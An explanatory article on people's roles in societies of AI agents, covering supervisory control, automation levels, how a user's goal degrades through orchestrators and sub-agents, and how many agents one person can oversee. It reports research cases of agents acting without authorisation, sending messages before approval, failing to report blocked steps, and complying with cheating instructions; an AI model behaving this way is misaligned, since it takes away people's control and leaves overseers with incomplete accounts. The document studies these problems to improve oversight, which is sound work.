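# Human members of AI agent societies: setting goals, supervising and intervening

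## What it means for a person to be a member of a society of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal, for example by running code or sending messages. An agent society is a group of agents that communicate, divide work or compete in a shared environment, and it is mixed when people are members too. Often, one person or a few people set the goals and step in when something goes wrong, while the agents do most of the work.

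The manager of a small clinic might ask a group of coding agents for a program that lets patients book appointments online. One agent, the orchestrator, splits the request into tasks and assigns them to other agents, its sub-agents. One sub-agent designs the database, another writes the booking page, and another writes and runs tests. They exchange files and messages, and the orchestrator collects the results and, if the work succeeds, delivers a working program to the manager. The manager has delegated the job, which means handing over both the task and the authority to carry it out. Here that authority includes creating files, installing software and perhaps opening an account with a hosting company.

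The clinic is the principal, the person or body on whose behalf the agents act. The manager is the human member, a person with a defined role in the society. In a one-person business, the same person is both. In a large hospital, the employee who directs the agents may only partly know the hospital's interests.

### What the person does there

The manager's being "in charge" combines several functions. She sets the goal when she asks for the program. She supplies information that the agents lack, such as the fact that the clinic closes on Wednesday afternoons. She judges results when she tries the booking page and finds it confusing. She authorises actions, such as sending the first reminder message to every patient. She can stop the work, and she answers for it to the clinic's owners and to any patient whose details leak.

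Different people can easily hold these functions. The receptionist may know far more than the manager about how double bookings happen, and an outside contractor may have the only password for shutting down the server, but neither of them will have to explain a leak to the patients.

An intervention is any human act that changes a running system. It can be a correction, a veto, a pause, a stop or a takeover, in which a person takes control from an automated system during a task. Changing the goal halfway through a task is also an intervention, but setting it at the start is not, because the system is not yet running.

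*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build systems that combine people and AI agents before they pursue full autonomy. People in such systems provide information, give feedback on outputs and take control when the stakes are high. The paper also asks designers to specify whether a given relation is supervision, delegation, cooperation or coordination, where many would just write "collaboration". It argues that a human supervisor makes accountability simpler because there is someone to designate as the responsible party. But naming a responsible person does not show that the person could have foreseen or prevented the error. A supervisor can have formal authority, the right to decide, while another member of the system has real authority, effective control over the decision.

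### In the loop, on the loop, and the history of supervisory control

A person is in the loop when the system needs that person's approval before it acts. A person is on the loop when the system acts without waiting for approval, but the person watches and can step in. If the booking program goes live only after the manager clicks "approve", she is in the loop. If the agents publish it themselves while she follows a dashboard with a stop button, she is on the loop. If she does nothing, for example because she is at lunch, the work waits in the first case and continues in the second.

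Neither arrangement guarantees that the person pays attention. A person in the loop may approve without reading. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. A person on the loop may face more agents than her fan-out, the number of agents she can keep working effectively at once.

Watching from on the loop is an old job that engineers call supervisory control. A person directs machines that run by themselves by instructing, monitoring and intervening from time to time. An early and influential account is *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviews the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching their depth limits, and nobody could yet build a robot that did one-off undersea tasks alone. The compromise was to give the machine a modest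 computer that could manage short stretches of work, and to leave planning and judgement to a person at the surface. This also eased the problem of slow communication, because an operator who steers every movement over a delayed link soon loses stable control, whereas one who sends whole instructions only waits longer between them.

Leaving a coding agent to fix a failing software test is much like operating an experimental robot arm at MIT in the late 1970s. The operator could record a string of commands for taking a nut off a bolt, save it, and start it with one button. The arm would then turn the nut and tug at it, turn again if the force reading showed that the nut still held, and return control to the operator once the nut was free. During the run, the operator could press a stop button or pull on the control stick to take over.

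As early as 1983, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described a growing number of supervisory jobs in which people had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

Sheridan and Verplank also proposed a ten-level scale of automation that researchers cited for decades. In the short form usually quoted, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and informs the person afterwards, always at level 7, on request at level 8, and only if the computer so decides at level 9. At level 10 it acts alone and disregards the person. The line between being in the loop and being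 on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6.

A single number cannot fully describe a system's automation, though, because the system can be highly automatic in one respect and manual in another. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided the work into four classes of function that designers can automate to different levels: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. The clinic's agents might gather error reports and diagnose the fault with no human help, propose a repair for the manager to choose, and wait for the contractor to install it. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so the manager's remaining work differs from the job she would have had without the agents.

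### Outside the system or inside the graph

All of these schemes describe one operator and one machine. An agent society has many parties, which raises the question of what position the person holds among them.

In many current systems, the person is not a member of the agent society but a reviewer of its output. The agents work until the software pauses for approval, and the reviewer then accepts or rejects the result. For example, a manager might see a finished booking program and a request to publish it, but not that one sub-agent guessed the opening hours and another built on that guess.

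Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, propose an alternative called HAS-Framework, where HAS stands for human-agent system. It represents people and agents as nodes *V* in one graph, *G* = (*V*, *E*). Every node, human or agent, has a role, responsibilities, capabilities, permissions to use particular tools, and a visibility scope, which determines what that member can see. Each link in *E* has a type that specifies whether one member may message another, delegate to it, supervise it, hand a task over to it or intervene in its work.

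The formal description treats people and agents alike. At each step *t*, an active member *i* receives an observation, *o*ᵢ = *O*ᵢ(*s*, *h*, *G*), which depends on the state *s* of the shared environment, the history *h* of the interaction so far, and the graph *G*. The member then picks an action from its own set *A*ᵢ, within the permissions granted by the graph and a separate policy on human participation. Two members can therefore see different things when they look at the same project. For the clinic, the designer could link the database agent to the receptionist for questions about bookings and allow only the contractor to work on the server. A question about opening hours would then go to someone who knows the answer, whereas a generic request for "human input" would go to whoever was at the screen.

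The difference may not go very deep. An approval gate can also be drawn as a graph, with one human node and one link, but drawing it that way changes nothing for the person at the gate. Her position depends on what she can see, when she can act, and whom she can reach. A member whose visibility scope covers only the orchestrator's summaries may know less than an outside auditor with the full log. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, a language model, GPT-4.1, played the human members. The framework describes positions that people could hold, but includes little about how real people would fill them.

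### Clarification, feedback and control

In HAS-Framework, people give input to the agents through three channels. Clarification settles missing, ambiguous or conflicting information before the agents commit to a plan or a step. Feedback lets a person evaluate, correct or refine existing output, such as a draft or a partial result. Control lets a person approve, veto, modify or take over a step, or carry it out herself. Either a person or an agent can open any of the channels. When an agent opens one, it pauses its work, and the software routes the request to a person connected to that agent in the graph. The reply is added to the agent's memory before work resumes.

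The same words can belong to different channels, so Wu and colleagues classify an event by its effect on the task. An event is control if it determines whether, how or by whom an action happens. Otherwise, it is feedback if it evaluates or corrects an existing product. The remaining events, which request or supply information, are clarification. "Do not send that message" is control when it blocks a message about to go out, whereas a complaint that the draft is too informal is feedback. Asking the manager which account to use is clarification, but asking her to log in to it is control because she then performs the action.

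The channels cover several of the manager's functions. The manager supplies information through clarification, judges results through feedback, and uses control both to authorise work and to stop it. The original goal is part of the task specification, and no channel covers answering for the outcome, because that involves people outside the graph.

### Five levels of human agency

A channel may exist but be closed in a given run. Wu and colleagues use a five-level scale to set how much say the person has. The scale goes back to *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), in which Shao and colleagues graded tasks from H1, where an agent needs no human involvement, to H5, where it cannot function without continuous involvement. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) relabelled the levels A1 to A5. A higher number means more human involvement, whereas on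 Sheridan and Verplank's scale it means less.

| Level | Name | What the person may do while the agents work |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Full automation | Nothing; the agents act within their own tools and permissions |
| A2 | Minimal human input | Give a fact or an approval at a few key points, without shaping the plan |
| A3 | Equal partnership | Clarify, criticise intermediate results, approve or veto protected actions, redirect the agents |
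| A4 | Agent-assisted | Also give direction unprompted, revise goals and plans, override the agents' choices |
| A5 | Human-driven | Run the process and make the final decisions, while the agents draft, suggest and carry out subtasks |

Levels A1 and A2 count as automation, in which agents replace most of the human effort, and A3 to A5 count as augmentation, in which the person keeps a substantial part. Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an airline customer who wants to move a booking to the cheapest economy flights a day later. At A1, the agent asks nothing, keeps the original business cabin and changes the booking without authorisation. At A3, it asks about the cabin and the flights, shows the customer a candidate and gets approval before making the change. At A4, the customer volunteers more information and approves more steps. The booking is correct at both A3 and A4, but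 A4 takes 50% more turns. Across the full benchmark, too, the value of human input depended on its timing and form as well as its amount.

The name "equal partner" for A3 is somewhat misleading, because in the experiments the person mostly waits for the agent to ask. The default settings switch off interventions that the person starts. The scale also has a problem that applies to the ten levels of 1978, which is that a single level may not describe a person's position in a project. A manager may want A1 for writing tests and A4 for anything that touches patient records.

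### What agents owe their human partners

Permissions and channels determine what the person may do, but not how the agents should behave towards her. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, address the agents' behaviour in what they call mixed-agent groups, where computer agents interact with each other and with people. In older designs, an agent repeated a simple cycle of acting, observing, updating its beliefs and deciding, and treated everyone else as part of the environment. Gal and Grosz argue that an agent in a mixed group has to represent others as actors with their own beliefs, who make decisions and respond to what it does. They add that designers must build in the capacity for collaboration from the start and cannot add it afterwards.

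In the strict sense used here, collaboration requires all members of a team to share an overarching goal. A self-driving car and the pedestrians around it have to coordinate, but they are not a team, because they are not trying to get to the same place. So an agent society may or may not be a team. The clinic's coding agents are a team if they all work towards the program the manager wants, but agents that bargain against each other in a marketplace are not, even if one person launched them all.

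Agents and the people who build them therefore have several duties. Agents should share only what their partners need, since every needless alert or irrelevant question takes attention. In some settings, an agent only needs to reason about the partner's actions that interact with its own, which makes it easier to judge when an interruption is worthwhile. People must be able to understand the agents' choices. If agents use deceptive strategies, for instance in negotiation, their developers must disclose this and explain why. Designers should also involve every group the system affects, which for the clinic means receptionists and patients as well as the manager who placed the order.

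These obligations fall on designers at least as much as on agents, and Gal and Grosz leave the underlying norms to be set by communities and public bodies outside the research. They wrote before agents built on large language models came into wide use, and conceded that laboratory successes had not yet led to large-scale deployment. Their demands still hold up well, because an agent that can write fluent messages can interrupt more often and mislead more convincingly than the systems they considered.

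### Neighbouring roles

People who do two familiar kinds of work with AI are not members of an agent society. Those who label training data or rate model outputs influence how future systems behave, but they have no role in a running task, so they cannot see or stop what the agents are doing for the clinic. Someone who chats with a single assistant does set goals and give feedback, and the broad definition of a human-agent system in Zou and colleagues would cover the exchange. But no other agents divide the work or pass messages, so there is no society to belong to, and the person usually decides what to do with each answer before it has any effect outside the chat.

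A person chatting with an AI assistant becomes the human member of an agent society if the assistant starts sub-agents to handle the request, whether or not the screen shows this.

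## How a person's goal reaches the agents

The clinic manager wants her booking program to text patients reminders of their appointments, but to leave out what each appointment is for, because families share phones. She has to put this goal into an instruction, the orchestrator has to turn the instruction into a plan and the plan into tasks, and the sub-agents have to act on those tasks. Each of these four steps can drop part of the goal or add something she never asked for.

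### From the wish to the written instruction

Suppose the manager types, "Text every patient a reminder the day before, with the appointment details. Respect their privacy." She doesn't mention the shared phones, because everyone at the front desk knows about them. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), connects such gaps with the authority gradient, an aviation term for a difference in rank or experience so large that it hampers communication. The senior person overestimates what the junior one knows and makes an incomplete request, which the junior one does not question. AI agents may be just as reluctant to question a request, because their training favours following instructions and pleasing the user.

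A longer instruction helps only up to a point. The manager could add a rule about shared phones, but some patients have asked for no texts at all, some are children whose parents get the messages, and some book at six in the evening for the next morning. She cannot list every case, because some arise only once the program is running. A general instruction such as "Respect their privacy" covers all the cases in a sense, but the agents must then work out what it requires in each one. For other parts of the goal, she has no rule to write down. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a compelling logo, where the person has to see drafts and react to them.

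People may also leave out how much they want to hand over. The manager, for example, did not say in her two sentences whether she wants to see the messages before the first one goes out. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 US adults with experience of AI to judge nine scenarios, each from a different area of life. Respondents were more willing to automate communication and travel than matters of mental or physical health. In their written answers, they often wanted the agent to do a large part of the work while they stayed involved, monitored it or made the final decision. The survey used hypothetical scenarios, so it does not show how people word real instructions.

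### The orchestrator's plan

Dividing the work lets each sub-agent specialise and gives it less to read. One will store phone numbers and appointments, another will write the messages, and a third will schedule them. In the plan, "appointment details" becomes a list of fields for name, time, doctor and type of visit. "Respect their privacy" becomes an order to encrypt the phone numbers. Encryption is sensible, but the manager had a different concern, which is now missing from the plan.

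Some requirements are hard to place in a plan because they span more than one task. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built test problems in which every important requirement spanned two branches of the work, so no sub-agent could satisfy it alone. A monthly limit on the clinic's combined hosting and text-message costs is one such requirement. Each sub-agent can choose a reasonably priced service, and together they can still exceed the limit unless the agent that merges their work checks the total.

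Chen and colleagues also review several 2026 studies in which requirements were lost without any attack on the system. Li and Wang tested how well agents retained policy facts in a finance benchmark. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the loss was 0% when one agent did everything and 85% when an orchestrator passed work to sub-agents, though this result comes from only one benchmark and a mid-sized model. Another group found that handover summaries tend to keep facts and drop the limits on their use. In the clinic's case, a summary would keep "the record includes the type of visit" but drop "for the doctor's eyes only".

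*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) points out that a condition can stop constraining the agents even when it stays in the text. Suppose the manager had asked to approve the wording before any message went out. A plan might still list "wording: awaiting manager's approval" while the scheduling sub-agent, which has no instruction to wait, starts sending. Searching the plan for the word "approval" would not reveal the problem, because the word is still there.

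### What the sub-agent receives

A sub-agent may have no information about the project except what the orchestrator writes to it. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, describes one such system. Its coding sub-agent receives a task and some context, both as free text, and starts a new conversation each time, although files in the shared workspace remain. The orchestrator's instructions are to be clear and include relevant context, but they don't specify what is relevant.

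In one run with Claude Opus 4.8, the job was to build a program that reviews contracts for compliance. The program had to read each uploaded document from a field called "file_data". The orchestrator told the sub-agent to expect files but didn't give the field's name. The sub-agent guessed and wrote code that tried three other names, so the finished program never read the contract.

*AppSci-Bench* separates three causes of such failures. In a hand-off loss, the orchestrator had the information but did not pass it on. In an elicitation gap, the orchestrator never obtained the information. In an implementation error, the sub-agent had the information but used it incorrectly. The failure involving the manager's shared phones came from an elicitation gap. She never mentioned the phones and no agent asked about them, so more careful messages between agents could not have fixed the problem.

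Agents also add details to a request as they pass it on. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search systems in which one model sends research questions to another, found that models put unsupported information into the questions they delegated. A single agent can do this too, but in a chain, the next agent may be unable to tell the addition from the original request. If the orchestrator writes "send at 8 a.m.", the scheduling sub-agent cannot tell that nobody at the clinic chose the time.

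### Actions and the way back up

The message-writing sub-agent has a list of four fields and a request for a friendly reminder, so it does its task correctly when it writes one that contains the patient's name, the time, the doctor and the words "HIV test".

The manager could still catch this if she heard about it, but information also gets lost on the way up. In an example from *Lost in Delegation*, an orchestrator asked its sub-agent to find growth figures on the World Bank's website. The sub-agent could not open a page because the site barred automated visitors, and it did not report this. The orchestrator therefore kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. Delegating the research keeps the orchestrator's working text short, but it does this by leaving out most of what happened. The manager is one step further away and may hear only that the reminders work.

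### How small losses multiply

As an illustration, if each handover independently preserves a given constraint with probability *p*, the constraint survives *n* handovers with probability *p*ⁿ. With an assumed *p* of 0.95, it survives four handovers with probability 0.81 and ten with probability 0.60. For it to survive ten handovers with probability 0.95, *p* would have to be about 0.995. If the manager has five constraints, the probability that all of them survive four handovers at *p* = 0.95 is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

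Real steps are unlikely to be independent. Agents that run on the same model probably drop the same kinds of constraint, so some constraints may survive a long chain while others disappear at the first summary. An agent that can read the original request may also restore what the plan left out. Chen and colleagues cite a study called MasDrift, in which attaching the original request to every call reduced unauthorised actions. In the calculation, this puts every agent one handover away from the manager's words instead of two or three. The agents still don't have her unwritten assumptions.

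### A party in Smallville

A goal spread well in an early experiment with agent societies, though the user gave it to just one agent. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) placed 25 agents in Smallville, a simulated town that resembled the computer game *The Sims*. The agents ran on a version of ChatGPT, kept a written memory of their experiences and made daily plans. The user gave one of them, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at her café from five to seven in the evening.

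Over two simulated days, Isabella invited friends and customers when she met them at the café and elsewhere. Her friend Maria helped to decorate and then invited Klaus, so the invitation reached at least one guest secondhand. Five agents, including Maria and Klaus, came at five o'clock. In a conventional game, a programmer would have had to script each character's behaviour.

The user had supplied slightly more than one idea, since the set-up also included Maria's crush on Klaus and a paragraph of biography for each agent. The goal was also unusually tolerant of errors. The party could still go ahead if many guests failed to appear, whereas one reminder that reveals a diagnosis to a patient's family is a serious failure. Park and colleagues report that the agents' most common errors included failing to retrieve relevant memories and inventing embellishments. These are the same kinds of loss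 and addition as in the clinic's project, but they did little harm here.

The user could enter Smallville as a character, either by taking over an existing agent or by arriving as a visitor. The other agents started conversations with this character, remembered what it did and formed opinions about it, as they did with each other. The user could also speak as an agent's "inner voice", which made the agent more likely to treat the message as a directive. When the inner voice told John, the pharmacist, that he was going to run against Sam in the local election, he decided to run and told his wife and son.

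A user who speaks as a character has about as much influence as a neighbour. A user who speaks as John's inner voice can almost command him, but the rest of the town sees only that John wants to be elected. The clinic manager's position is somewhat like the inner voice's, because her sub-agents receive her wishes as tasks from the orchestrator. Ferreira (2026) points out in a theoretical paper, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, that the delegator, who assigns a task, may not be the principal. A sub-agent's delegator is the orchestrator, but its principal is still the clinic. A sub-agent that confuses the two will give anything the orchestrator made up the same weight as the clinic's requirements.

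### Scope, authority and checkable results

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues want every delegated task to come with explicit terms: a defined role, resource limits, a schedule for progress reports and an exact level of autonomy. An agent might have to follow a narrow specification exactly, or it might be allowed to set its own sub-goals and delegate further. The clinic's message writer could get a narrow specification, under which it composes a text from the patient's first name and the time but sends nothing.

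The second proposal is that authority should be able to shrink along the chain but never grow. An agent that delegates part of its task passes on only the permissions that this part needs. The orchestrator can therefore grant a sub-agent only permissions it received from the manager, and that sub-agent can grant the next one only permissions it received from the orchestrator. Digital access tokens could enforce this. A token might open one folder on a shared drive for reading only, and each agent that passes it on could add restrictions but not remove any. A separate set of permissions would govern what an agent may grant to others, since an agent fit to use a patient database may not be fit to judge who else should use it.

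Reducing an agent's authority can enforce a constraint even when the instruction stating it has been lost. An agent that writes texts to patients cannot reveal the type of visit if it has no access to that information, even if nobody told it that some patients share phones. But this works only for constraints that can be expressed as limits on access. No permission setting corresponds to "do not alarm elderly patients", and two sub-agents can together exceed the limit on combined costs while each stays within its permissions.

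To make results checkable, Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent delegates a task only if someone can check the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complicated to check, the agent divides the task further until available methods, such as automated software tests, can check each piece. The receiving agent learns in advance what evidence it must supply, and declines the task if it cannot. For the reminders, a test could generate messages for a thousand invented appointments and fail if any message named a type of visit. When agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B checks C's work, and A checks both B's work and B's check of C's work.

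Dividing a task does not make a matter of taste objective, however, and a test covers only the cases its writer thought of. A manager who forgot to mention the shared phones in her instruction would probably leave them out of the test too. Tomašev and colleagues accept that errors may surface long after a task has passed its checks, and that the procedure is not worthwhile for short, routine tasks. They report no experiments.

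Chen and colleagues tested a related method. Their orchestrator turned each requirement into an exact quotation from the user's request and a condition that ordinary software could check. The software discarded any quotation that did not appear in the request, and later checked the final decision against the list of requirements. In runs that included both simulated attacks and ordinary errors, the method with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model checking the same runs caught 59.0%. When the researchers supplied a correct list, the software caught every violation, so the remaining failures came from how the orchestrator interpreted the request.

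The method did not clearly help in ordinary conditions. With no attacker present, 11.1% and 16.7% of runs on two other small models ended in a violation, compared with 2.8% and 8.3% when the orchestrator passed on its requirements in a plain structured format. The researchers did not test whether these differences could be due to chance, and all the tasks were synthetic. Still, the result fits the other evidence that software can protect a list of requirements very well but cannot check whether the list contains what the person meant.

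### Clarifying questions

An agent should respond to an elicitation gap by asking a question. If the orchestrator had asked which details may appear in a text, the manager would have remembered the shared phones at once. Tomašev and colleagues explain why agents don't ask by using a concept from organisation theory, the zone of indifference. This is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. The range is wide for current AI systems, because a model usually complies unless a request clearly breaks one of its safety rules. A small misunderstanding can therefore pass from agent to agent along a chain, because none of them has a reason to refuse it. They call for agents that notice when a request is permitted but ambiguous, and then challenge it or ask a person. Ferreira adds other options for an agent in doubt, such as waiting, monitoring the situation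 or deliberately doing nothing.

An agent can ask only about an ambiguity it notices. A sub-agent given a list of four fields sees a clear task and has no reason to ask. The orchestrator is more likely to notice the ambiguity because it still has the manager's words, "details" and "privacy", which can conflict. If a sub-agent does ask, its question may go to the orchestrator, which can answer with another guess. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest fixed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for renewed authority. Too many of these requests would exhaust the manager's attention, which is already limited by the number of agents she supervises.

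### Changes of goal during the work

Even a complete instruction can go out of date. The manager may ask for reminders by text and email, drop the email a day later, and then decide that two days' notice is better than one. Requests that the user has withdrawn can still shape the result, which *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls intent drift.

One study turned automatically gradable tasks into conversations in which the user revises the request several times before settling on a final version. Across 627 cases, the mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more superseded and withdrawn information. Eight models also produced fully correct solutions significantly less often than when they received the same final task in a single message. A tool that wrote out the currently valid requirements before the model answered raised the mean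 score on a general test set from 0.367 to 0.467, but most of the tasks' difficulty remained.

These were conversations with a model. In an agent society, the change must also reach sub-agents that are already at work. In the framework of Tomašev and colleagues, a new specification triggers a review of the whole delegation, which may lead to a small adjustment or a new plan with new tasks. Sub-agents that start afresh with every call, like the one in *AppSci-Bench*, would have no memory of the old request, but they would find the files left by earlier calls, including a finished email module that is no longer wanted.

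### When a vague goal suits the person

The manager would have been glad to be more precise, but other people have reasons to stay vague. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) studied this with a task long used to measure cheating. A participant sees a die roll, reports the number, and earns that many US cents. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

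In the first study, 597 people in the United States either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple computer program do it. Those who delegated used one of three interfaces.

| Condition | What the participant did | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported ten rolls | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Wrote down which number to report for each of the six outcomes | Every rule matched the roll | About 75% |
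| Examples | Chose one of three datasets to train the program | The dataset with accurate reports | About 50% |
| High-level goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | The "maximize accuracy" end | About 15% |

In a second study, with 801 people, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, and the shares among them were much the same.

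Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of cheating, which includes having to see oneself as dishonest. A participant who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has spelled out the lie, whereas one who turns a dial towards profit has only expressed a preference and left the program to determine which rolls to falsify. The second participant can plausibly deny cheating, even to themselves. This does not fully explain the results, because honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points with explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

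The dial result needs some caution because only one of the seven settings counted as honest. A participant choosing at random would have had a 14% chance of landing in the honest group, which is close to the observed share. The findings held when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial, and when they compared the reported numbers instead of categories, but random settings would have raised the reported numbers too. The examples interface has the same weakness to a lesser degree, with one honest option in three. The questions about moral emotions at the end of the studies gave no clear results, so plausible deniability remains an inference from behaviour.

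In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, as the clinic manager does. They classified about 25% of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, a share similar to that with explicit rules and far lower than with the dial. Independent raters classified 40% that way. The study found no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from human agents. Being able to write vague instructions was apparently not enough to produce the effect of the dial.

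When an instruction asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 79%, whereas many human agents refused even though refusing cost them money. In a fourth study, on declaring income for tax, the models complied less often, but still more often than people. A general reminder about honesty and fairness had limited effect on the three newer models. An explicit ban on misreporting the die roll, added to the end of the participant's own instruction, worked best. Such a ban is hard to write for an unforeseen task, and in an agent society each agent would also have to pass it on intact to the next.

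All four models belong to an older generation, and later ones may behave differently. The stakes were a few cents, and the experiments did not include social factors such as collusion or a shared history. Each participant dealt with one agent at a time, so the studies cannot show whether people would ask for more cheating if their instructions passed through an orchestrator and several sub-agents.

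## How many agents one person can supervise

The clinic manager needs a minute to answer a question about shared phones. If she also has agents working on the payroll, the website and the vaccine stock, she has to divide her time among their questions too. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes this as a shift in oversight from issuing commands to allocating attention.

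In organisation theory, span of control is the number of subordinates who report directly to one manager. Robotics researchers found a way to calculate a similar number for machines, called fan-out.

### Neglect time and interaction time

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich start from a simple robot that travels in whatever direction the user sets and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. The longer the user looks elsewhere, the more likely the robot has stopped. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot can be left alone before its performance falls below the lowest level the user will accept. Interaction time (IT) is how long one round of attention takes, including the time to see what is wrong, decide what to do and give the instruction, and the user usually spends most of it thinking.

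An agent that works for NT minutes and then needs IT minutes of attention repeats this cycle every NT + IT minutes, so it takes up a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of the person's time. Fan-out is the number of such fractions that fit into one person:

fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose each of the manager's agents works acceptably for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of her time. The cycle lasts 15 minutes, so she can keep 15/3 = 5 agents going. While the first agent works through its 12 minutes, she attends to the other four for 3 minutes each, then returns to the first just as it needs her.

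Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used the same idea in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* to work out how much free time a robot and its interface leave for other tasks. Olsen and Goodrich describe an experiment by Crandall in which people did mental arithmetic while steering a robot. With a more autonomous robot, they did many more sums and steered slightly better. Researchers can also measure fan-out directly by adding robots until the results stop improving.

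A longer neglect time does not always raise fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that runs alone for a long time but accepts instructions only in formal logic, which take so long to write that the user gains nothing. If a coding agent can work for an hour only after its manager has spent half an hour on a specification, the formula gives 60/30 + 1 = 3 agents, fewer than with short instructions and frequent visits. Trust also matters, because a user who distrusts a robot will interrupt it long before it fails. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore use activity time instead, which is how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command.

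### Waiting

With five agents, the manager has no spare minute, and the plan works only if they need her strictly in turn. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a machine spends waiting for its operator. With waiting time WT, the formula becomes

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each of the manager's agents waits 3 minutes before she gets to it, her fan-out falls from 5 to 12/(3 + 3) + 1 = 3.

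Some of the time agents spend waiting for human help comes from queues. A person can work on only one complex problem at a time, so when two agents need help at the same time, one waits until the person has finished with the other. The rest comes from operators losing situation awareness, the grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator who has lost it does not notice that a machine needs help, and the delay can last from seconds to minutes. Both overloaded and bored operators can lose it.

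Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with a simulation in which one operator supervised four unmanned aircraft that largely flew themselves. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and lost situation awareness caused most of the waiting. Under management by exception, where the automation goes ahead unless the operator objects, queues should shrink, but predicted capacity was still 36% lower than without waits. The formula is meant as an upper limit and does not predict how many machines a particular person can handle. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators did much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the manager's 15-minute cycle, that limit allows 10.5 minutes of attention, again enough for only three agents.

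In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use AI agents every day about the minutes they spend waiting for an agent. Staying to watch felt like a waste of time, but those who switched to something else lost track of the work. One said a run might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour", and often didn't notice when it had finished.

Recalling what an agent was doing also lengthens each interaction. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a person has to remember the state of every robot, so interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows. If the manager needs an extra minute per visit to recall an agent's work, her fan-out without any waiting is 4 instead of 5. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report in *Fan-Out Revisited* that a newer model built around the human element is more accurate than the usual ones based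 on neglect time.

### Agents that depend on each other

The formulas describe similar machines that work independently, but the clinic's agents share a database. When one agent changes the appointment table, another's booking page may stop working. The manager then has to compare the two agents' work, which takes longer than checking each alone. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict, or 10 pairs for five agents and 45 for ten. If each pair takes her half a minute per cycle, four agents fill all 15 minutes: 12 for ordinary attention and 3 for reconciling their work.

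For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once, most often three. Eleven of them divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output, and one developer found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who can have seven agent terminals open at once, but they do not show him how a decision in one affects the work in another.

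An orchestrator can do the reconciling instead, but then the person may never learn which conflicts arose or how it settled them.

### Sixteen developers with a dashboard

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, a program that runs alongside a developer's usual coding tools. Before the work starts, a language model looks for tasks that change the same file or depend on each other's results, and proposes which agent should do what and in which order. During the work, the program logs each session, writes summaries and shows each agent as a card on one dashboard. The card blinks yellow when the agent needs an answer and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished.

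Sixteen developers from one company tried ParallelPilot. All had run agents in parallel before, but 15 rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced. Each worked on two small software projects of six tasks, one with ParallelPilot and one without, and had 20 minutes per project. The researchers varied the order of the two conditions and which project was used for each.

| Average per participant | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
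|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Largest number of agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking the agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

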